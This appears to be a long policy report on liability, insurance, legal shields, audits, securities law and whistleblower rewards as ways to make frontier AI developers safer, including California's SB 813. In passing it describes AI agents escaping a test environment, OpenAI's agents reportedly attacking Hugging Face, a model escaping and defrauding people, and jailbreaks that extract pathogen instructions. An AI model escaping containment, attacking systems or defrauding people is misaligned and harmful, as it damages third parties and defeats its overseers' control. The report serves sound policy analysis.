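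Damages are also hard to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where people were hurt. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits it may not be feasible. He also accepts that some contributions to a race between developers are too indirect for courts to penalize. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another then rushes out a dangerous system, the victims can't realistically sue the first company.

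### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change American liability law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle, nationwide, the question Garcia's case left open. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

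### Europe's new rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive dealt mainly with how claims would be proved. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault caused what the system did.

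Some of the same ideas survive in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. In the cyberattack example, these rules raise the share of harms that lead to a judgment, which reduces the need to multiply damages.

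The directive also helps victims of misuse, because a manufacturer stays fully liable to them when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. Victims must still show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model would probably be defective if it explained how to grow a pathogen after one simple trick, but might not be if it did so only after weeks of expert effort.

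Several limits make the directive less useful against a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, so it doesn't cover the losses of businesses and governments in a pandemic. The directive exempts free open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The defence could help frontier developers, who often don't know why their models behave as they do.

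The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The new directive no longer allows a cap, but this makes no difference once the damages exceed what the developer owns.

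## Insurance: private insurers as regulators

A developer that might have to pay large damages has a reason to buy insurance, and its insurer then loses money if the developer is careless. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope insurers will therefore push AI companies towards safety. All three work for or advise the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Insurers once pushed builders towards safety too. For example, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. Insurers' record of improving safety is good in nuclear power but poor in computer security.

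### How insurance could make a developer careful

Suppose a developer's AI agents could escape from a test and do $500 million of damage to other companies. The chance of this is 4% a year, but monitoring that costs $6 million a year would cut it to 1%. The expected damage would then fall from $20 million a year to $5 million. (These figures are invented.)

A developer that is liable for the damage its agents cause looks for insurance. An insurer studies how the company tests its agents and offers a policy for $22 million a year, or $7 million if the developer installs a monitoring system. The developer installs the system because it costs $6 million and saves $15 million in premiums. The insurer sends engineers to check that the system is running, and can cancel the policy if it isn't. If agents escape anyway, the insurer pays the victims, finds out what went wrong and changes the terms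 it offers other developers.

Insurers' incentive to regulate AI developers depends on what the developers are liable for. If courts don't hold developers liable when terrorists misuse their models, an insurer won't expect to pay claims after a biological attack and has no reason to inspect the safeguards against one.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. This is known as moral hazard. If the insurer in the example charged $15 million with or without monitoring, the developer would save $6 million by switching the monitoring off. Insurers try to prevent this by making the customer pay part of each claim, by inspecting, and by adjusting the price. Inspections and price adjustments work only if the insurer can tell what the developer is doing.

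Adverse selection arises earlier, when the insurer sells the policy. Suppose an insurer can't tell which of two developers has monitoring. To cover its average expected loss, it must charge each of them at least $12.5 million. The developer with monitoring has an expected loss of $5 million and may refuse to pay that much. If it refuses, only the developer without monitoring is left, and the price rises to at least $20 million.

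Correlated losses can leave an insurer unable to pay. Suppose it sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year, and the chance of paying more than $200 million in any year is less than 1 in 500. If the businesses all use the same model and claim only when a fault hits them all, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion at once. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

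### When insurers reduce harm

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. AIUC employs him but did not fund the research. He argues that insurers can help only if companies were already taking too little care and the insurer has a better reason to correct this than the companies do. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to consider it.

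The evidence on pollution fits this argument. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that costly leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when a state closed its public clean-up fund and left owners to buy private insurance. Trout reports that insurance has had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and has sometimes made things worse.

A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid paying for harm instead of preventing it. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have mostly coached them on how not to get sued. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves companies less to argue about in court.

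He expects the best results from a specialised insurer with few rivals, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). In a competitive market, an insurer can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. But under negligence law, a monopoly insurer might prefer the whole industry to keep its standards low, since courts tend to judge a company by what its competitors do.

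Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes that would hurt outsiders. They are racing for customers, their rivals can copy safety research, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident. He thinks insurers have much less to correct when a faulty product harms its own buyers, because those buyers can switch to a competitor.

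He had previously argued that the main problem was developers' inability to pay damages, and was surprised to change his mind. Even with several policies, a company can probably buy no more than about $20 billion of cover, and Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. Neither they nor an insurer could pay for a pandemic that costs trillions.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. Officials hoped insurers would learn which protections worked by studying claims, and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years to adopt. Advocates of private AI regulation make much the same argument today.

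The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to improve security. Insurers lacked data, because the law required companies to report few incidents other than thefts of personal information. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

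Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it required two-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could switch to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

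Insurers also did not learn much from cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. Those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which protections were in place, because victims could use the record in court. The fear of liability therefore deprived insurers of information they needed to prevent later attacks.

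Trout replies that cyber insurers priced the risk well overall. In 2017 they paid out only about 32% of the premiums they collected, although one attack that year, NotPetya, cost insurers some $3 billion. But an insurer can charge the right total without making any customer safer, and Trout accepts that these figures are little evidence of how well insurers priced the risk of individual companies.

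He argues more convincingly that crude premiums can still slow a developer down. If the price rises with the number of customers or the riskiness of their industries, the developer pays more to deploy its model widely. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, but this helps only if insurers know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement about that for AI. They want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits now, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

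### Nuclear power

American insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power stations on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators carry insurance, clarified who was liable, and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which still provides the compulsory liability cover. Operators buy $500 million of it for each site. A 1975 amendment also requires all operators to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the site's insurance covers. That second layer now comes to roughly $16 billion.

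ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the power stations, and stations with poor ratings pay a surcharge on their premiums. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public body that licenses reactors, so they seem to measure something real.

The insurers also judged the overall danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of this accuracy may have been luck, because insurers usually charge extra for unfamiliar risks, but it is still the best sign that they can price a rare disaster with very little data.

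ANI's inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators had been required to share the cost of accidents since 1975, but this had not led them to police each other. They began only after the accident, when they realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every power station and puts pressure on the weak ones. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums.

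NEIL mainly insures reactor owners' equipment and lost output, while ANI covers harm to the public. Operators would have had good reason to protect their own reactors even if they did not care about people living nearby. An AI mutual that covered harm to outsiders could not rely on its members having the same motive.

The NRC also deserves much of the credit, because it can take away an operator's licence. INPO once forced out a power station owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurers, INPO or the NRC. Nuclear power is therefore a good precedent for adding insurance to public regulation, but a poor one for replacing regulation with insurance.

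| | Cyber insurance | Nuclear insurance | Insurance for frontier developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Very many, of all kinds | About a hundred reactors | A handful of leading companies |
| How insurers check them | Mostly questionnaires | Engineers visit the site | No established method |
| What sets the premium | Mostly revenue and industry | A base price plus a rating of the site | Little loss data to go on |
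| Competition among insurers | Strong | One pool for compulsory liability cover | Few insurers willing to offer much |
| Public regulator | Few reporting duties until recently | Must license every reactor | No licence needed in the United States |

CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a fault in an AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear system for every company that uses AI. It is weaker against a policy that covers only a few developers, though their insurer could still face thousands of claims from one fault.

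### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurers are preparing to cover less. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that a business used AI might be enough for it to lose cover. However, insurers may not use every exclusion they request. AIG asked for permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

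The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI fully met only one and failed three, including a limit on the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to find out what its customer is doing.

A few specialists do offer cover. Munich Re pays if an AI system misses an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla covers losses of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, and comes closest in AI to the process in the invented example. But AIUC mostly covers AI products that businesses sell, and Trout's own analysis suggests that insurers add least when the people at risk are a product's buyers.

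In July 2026, AIUC also published a report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the risks insurers already carry from AI agents. It estimated that over 90% of these risks fall under older policies that were priced without considering AI. AIUC would gain if insurers took this estimate seriously, but the estimate is consistent with the rush to file exclusions.

AI developers have little insurance relative to the claims against them. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost five times as much. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can set aside money for claims, but it doesn't assess the risk independently because the developer owns it.

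Developers also pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business contract caps its liability to a customer at that customer's fees from the previous 12 months. Weil and Arnold would let companies divide liability by contract in this way, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate.

Insurers are finding it hard to learn about the newest dangers. Anthropic lets only vetted users work with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot properly evaluate models released this way. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions. Insurers would need this kind of evidence, but CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed to provide the log. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was already drafting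 exclusions for AI agents.

### Making insurance compulsory

Trout doubts that developers will buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily, because the most overconfident companies are the least likely to want it. There is evidence that requiring it can work. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas made oil and gas producers arrange financial cover for environmental damage, many of the smallest producers left the industry, and the small ones that stayed had better environmental records. A similar rule for AI could make developers safer but also reduce competition.

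Trout warns that a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve little. If it applied to thousands of companies, required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would leave out catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He would require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks, from a financially strong insurer that none of them owns alone.

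Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured amount a year for cover of a few hundred million dollars. He expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford. Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell such a policy, so Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers don't.

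Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to create a mutual insurer, which is to make developers share the cost of each other's catastrophes. They might then set one up themselves, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The nuclear operators' experience after 1975 suggests that shared liability may not be enough unless a disaster also makes companies take the risk seriously.

The $2 billion limit has the weakness of any capped policy. Because the insurer would lose no more in a $4 trillion pandemic than in a $3 billion cyberattack, it would concentrate on preventing whichever was more likely, probably the smaller disaster. Trout expects a high limit to do little harm, because he thinks developers and insurers would not take much more care beyond a certain level of damages. That may be true of general caution, but preventing a pandemic requires different precautions from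 preventing a cyberattack.

The spare capital of all American property and liability insurers came to about $1.1 trillion in 2023, well short of the cost of that pandemic. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a public backstop that would pay for catastrophic losses above what private insurers can bear. A backstop that was free, or priced the same for every developer, would create more moral hazard.

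Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Developers that use more than a certain amount of training computation would have to take part. The premiums would make developers pay for the risk of disasters that private insurers ignore. But officials would have to judge which developers are more dangerous, and advocates of private regulation doubt that officials can do this. Trout also acknowledges that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence.

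AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would receive regular payments from the developer but lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. The bonds could bring in capital that insurers lack, but most bondholders would not have the staff or access to inspect a developer.

Compulsory cover also can't make insurers foresee a new kind of disaster. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism, and Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Governments had not foreseen the attacks either, which is a reason to expect only modest foresight from both insurers and governments.

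### Whether insurers make better auditors

Weil argues for insurers as examiners because they put their own capital at risk. Cyber insurers had capital at risk too, but most still relied on questionnaires. They could make a profit by charging large companies more, without knowing which ones were careful. ANI had more reason to inspect, because it insured a small number of very dangerous sites and had no rival to undercut it. Capital at risk seems to produce good audits only when inspecting clients is more profitable than setting premiums without inspection.

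Trout's mandate would create similar conditions for frontier AI, but developers would own the mutual he prefers and elect its board. They would again control their own examiner, which is part of the problem Weil wants to solve. Each developer would want the others to be careful, which should help, but all of them might prefer standards that cost little to meet for harms that rarely lead to a successful lawsuit. An insurers' pool would be more independent, but Trout expects it to charge more and do less to prevent losses.

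Like the cyber insurers' lawyers, an AI insurer would have a reason to keep bad news private. Its inspectors might usefully get a faulty filter fixed, but the public would not learn about the fault unless the law required disclosure, as Weil proposes. For the largest risks, insurers should probably have to send their findings directly to a regulator that can stop a release. INPO's peer pressure worked partly because INPO could turn to the NRC when a company refused to listen.

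## Rewards for accepting audits: legal protection, contracts and investors

Liability and insurance make carelessness expensive. Governments, customers and investors can also reward developers that accept audits. Of these rewards, American legislators have discussed protection from lawsuits the most. It is awkward because a state that offers it reduces developers' liability to get more auditing.

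### Ball's shield

While a developer holds a certificate under Ball's voluntary scheme, nobody can bring a tort claim against it for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. If an attacker used a certified developer's model to help make a pathogen, the victims' families could sue the attacker but not the developer.

Developers would stay liable for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and for harm from their own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people, so the shield probably wouldn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It also doesn't cover workplace accidents or claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. It is less clear whether it would cover claims by families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, because a court would have to decide whether someone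 who harms himself has "misused" the model.

A developer can lose its protection if it stops meeting the private body's standard. It also loses protection if the government revokes the body's licence, however careful the developer was.

Ball would accept weaker versions. The shield could apply only to incidents below a set number of deaths or, for example, $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care until someone showed otherwise, or the protection could end altogether, which would let the families of pandemic victims sue.

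### Why Ball prefers this to lawsuits and rules

Ball's main argument against lawsuits is that AI will become a platform for nearly everything people do, like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which one discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and starts selling it. If the seller had to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water. Courts usually limit liability to harms a company could foresee, but Ball doubts this would help a developer, because almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

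He also thinks lawsuits work badly in practice. The federal scheme for vaccine injuries passes on about 85% of the money to victims, a far larger share than ordinary lawsuits do. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese AI agent Manus ran partly on Anthropic's models, so someone it harmed would probably sue Anthropic, however small Anthropic's share of the blame. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, one case at a time.

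Ball objects to a central regulator because it would be slow and because lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions that AI threatens would all lobby it to hold the technology back. He argues that several competing private bodies would be harder to capture. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball sees optional certification as a way to test his proposal against the present system, since a developer that finds lawsuits less burdensome can stay out.

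The comparison with platforms is only partly convincing. Ball himself notes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so their protection came with compulsory rules. Under his proposal, a developer could decline the shield and avoid all oversight. The market test has a similar problem because it shows which system developers prefer, while the people an attack would hurt have no say in the choice.

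### What a shield takes away

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a bill based on the same idea, gives the main objection, which is that a developer that has its certificate has little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier asks. The analysis also warns that companies using a certified model might avoid investigating its dangers so that nobody could prove they had caused harm intentionally.

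How much incentive disappears depends on the certificate's legal effect in court. Take the monitoring system from the earlier example, which costs $0.5 billion a year and prevents an average of $0.8 billion of harm from cyberattacks. Suppose customers' misuse causes all of this harm and the certifier doesn't require the system. The developer will buy it only if victims would win more than 62.5% of the time (0.5 divided by 0.8). The winning rates in the table are invented.

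| Effect of the certificate in court | Cases that victims win | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| Evidence of care, which the court weighs with the rest | 90% | $0.72 billion | Yes |
| Presumption of due care, which the victim must overcome | 50% | $0.4 billion | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

Ball can reply that certification demands more than ordinary care, so a good certifier would require the monitoring anyway. If it did, the legal protection would do no harm in this case. But a certifier, like a regulator, can only require safeguards it has thought of.

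The value of legal protection to developers also depends on the lawsuits it blocks. Courts already excuse many companies when criminals misuse their products. If they treat AI developers the same way, few will undergo a demanding audit for protection they hardly need. If courts are strict, more developers will volunteer, but the public will lose more lawsuits that could have succeeded.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

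Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 with a broader shield than Ball's and became law in 2026 without one.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | None |
| September 2026, as signed | A suitable audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

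Under the first version, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one. Unlike Ball's shield, the defence covered gross negligence and protected companies that used a certified system as well as its developer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company could have put certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and if a car running it killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued anyone involved. The attorney general also had to designate at least one certifier and could not change a certifier's plan.

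Two groups that are usually on opposite sides, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, both opposed the bill. The Chamber complained of vague criteria such as "heightened care". The Consumer Attorneys, who represent injured people, said that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, so the bill would matter mainly when the standards were bad.

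At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This was probably a small reward, because someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence might have been enough to defeat the presumption.

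The bill then stalled. In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said it would return with a different type of legal protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. But the version amended on January 5, 2026 had no legal protection for certified developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, shows that the amendment removed the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the new version without explaining the change.

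Opposition to the shield is the most likely reason it was removed. The Judiciary Committee's staff had attacked it, and a coalition of consumer and children's groups had urged McNerney to remove it. By July 2026 those groups and the Consumer Attorneys no longer appeared among the bill's registered opponents, who were now all business associations. But removing the shield also removed the main reason to volunteer, and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the new version lacked "clear incentives".

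In July, an amendment restored a little of the legal value of audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the change, which makes an audit that follows a published standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Legislators later dropped the commission, which the Chamber of Commerce had criticised, arguing that its seven members could not know enough about every use of AI.

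The legal shield in SB 813 failed, but the bill passed its last Senate vote 37 to 0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Weil's essay on private verifiers, however, says that the bill itself failed.

### What California's two laws offer now

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

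The clause on lawsuits makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention whether the developer passed, so a victim's lawyer might try to use a bad audit against the developer. If the Consumer Attorneys are right that courts could already consider this kind of evidence, the clause also adds little to the law.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, sets up the registry of AI auditors and rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. It doesn't require audits either. California legislators have repeatedly tried to require audits and then removed the requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says this was dropped because nobody had settled who could do the audits and by what standards. In a letter on AB 1405, four business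 groups called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The two new laws should weaken these reasons for not requiring audits.

### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut has kept more of the original bargain. Its Department of Consumer Protection will run a multi-year pilot and may approve up to five IVOs. According to Weil, their certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. That could mean either a presumption of due care or a rule that treats the certificate as evidence. In the invented example, these two rules lead the developer to opposite decisions about monitoring. The pilot will produce evidence only if companies volunteer, and protection in one state's courts may not persuade a developer to do so when people can still sue it in the other 49 states.

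Virginia has so far ordered only a study. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the measure a month before Connecticut's bill passed, according to Fathom, which promotes the model. The Transparency Coalition expects the study to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. Ohio legislators have their own proposal. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers, rather than developers, from lawsuits.

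### Buyers who demand an audit

Other rewards don't require a state to give up any liability, and several already exist in some form.

| Reward | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Californian rules for AI vendors; federal security assessments of cloud services | Buying only from developers whose safeguards against catastrophe have passed an examination |
| Private customers | Voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | Widespread demand for audits of catastrophic risk |
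| Investors | Securities law against false statements | Catastrophe bonds tied to AI disasters |
| Payments to whistleblowers | Rewards for exposing fraud on investors or the federal government | Rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips |

California now requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). These are real risks, but a company could satisfy such rules without showing that its model refuses to help with a pathogen.

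Federal cloud computing shows that buyers can create a market for audits. Under the FedRAMP programme, which began in 2011, cloud companies pay an accredited assessor to examine their security before federal agencies use their services. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used some cloud services that had not gone through the programme. An agency that badly wanted the best AI model might likewise use it without an audit.

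The Pentagon long let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections. Although the Pentagon is the world's largest buyer, it planned to start requiring outside certification widely only in November 2026, about seven years after that report.

Private customers can demand certificates too, but a certificate that is easy to get may attract the wrong companies. Benjamin Edelman (2011) studied websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged the sites it certified. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did not have this problem. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's standard did not keep them out. A careless AI developer would have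 the same motive to seek an easy certificate.

Customers also mostly pay to prevent their own losses. A bank may pay more for an AI agent with proof that it won't leak account details, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards against a pandemic.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors a stronger legal claim if the company's safety statements turn out to be false. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

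Suppose a developer sells 500 million shares at $100 each and states in its offering documents that a biological weapons filter runs on every product. The shares fall to $70 after it emerges that the filter never ran on one product, and a court attributes $20 of that fall to the false statement. The buyers could claim up to $10 billion, which is 10,000 times the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois. They would have to sue within three years of the offering. For false statements outside the offering documents, such as in a later safety report, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

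The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a good reason to have an auditor check factual claims before they publish them. But it also gives them a reason to be vague, because courts usually treat a promise to take safety seriously as too general to support a lawsuit, while a statement that a filter runs on every product is either true or false.

Securities law also lets a company protect itself by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, would find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, because it warned them of one. They could still sue if it concealed that a particular safeguard was broken.

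Boeing faced such cases over the 737 MAX. After the first crash, it publicly said the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although its own reviewers had identified a safety problem with the software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors. Shareholders had separately sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Both settlements were large, but they came only after two crashes, and they compensated investors or the company, not the victims' families.

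### Paying whistleblowers

An employee may know that a filter is broken when the auditor doesn't, so paying employees to come forward would be a useful check on audits. In the earlier example, honesty was more profitable only if an auditor with a 5% chance of exposure stood to lose more than $400 million. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 25%, the threshold would fall to $80 million.

There is good evidence that financial rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. In a 2010 study of fraud at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the payments may not explain the whole gap.

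Two federal whistleblower reward schemes already apply to AI developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf when a contractor defrauds it, and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its security to win federal contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.6 million. If federal contracts required AI safety audits, an engineer who exposed a faked audit might be able to claim a reward under the Act.

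Both schemes pay people for exposing lies to investors or the government, so an employee who reports that a model is unsafe earns nothing if the company never claimed it was safe. California's SB 53 protects employees who report the risk of a critical safety incident, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes, but it doesn't pay them.

A state could copy the federal schemes by offering a share of the fines under its AI law, but the fines are small. In Illinois, 30% of the largest fine for a first violation would be $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer whose shares in the developer are worth millions. A fixed reward from a public fund could be larger, but it would tempt whistleblowers to exaggerate, as bounties tempt private regulators, so it would need rules against paying for exaggerated reports.
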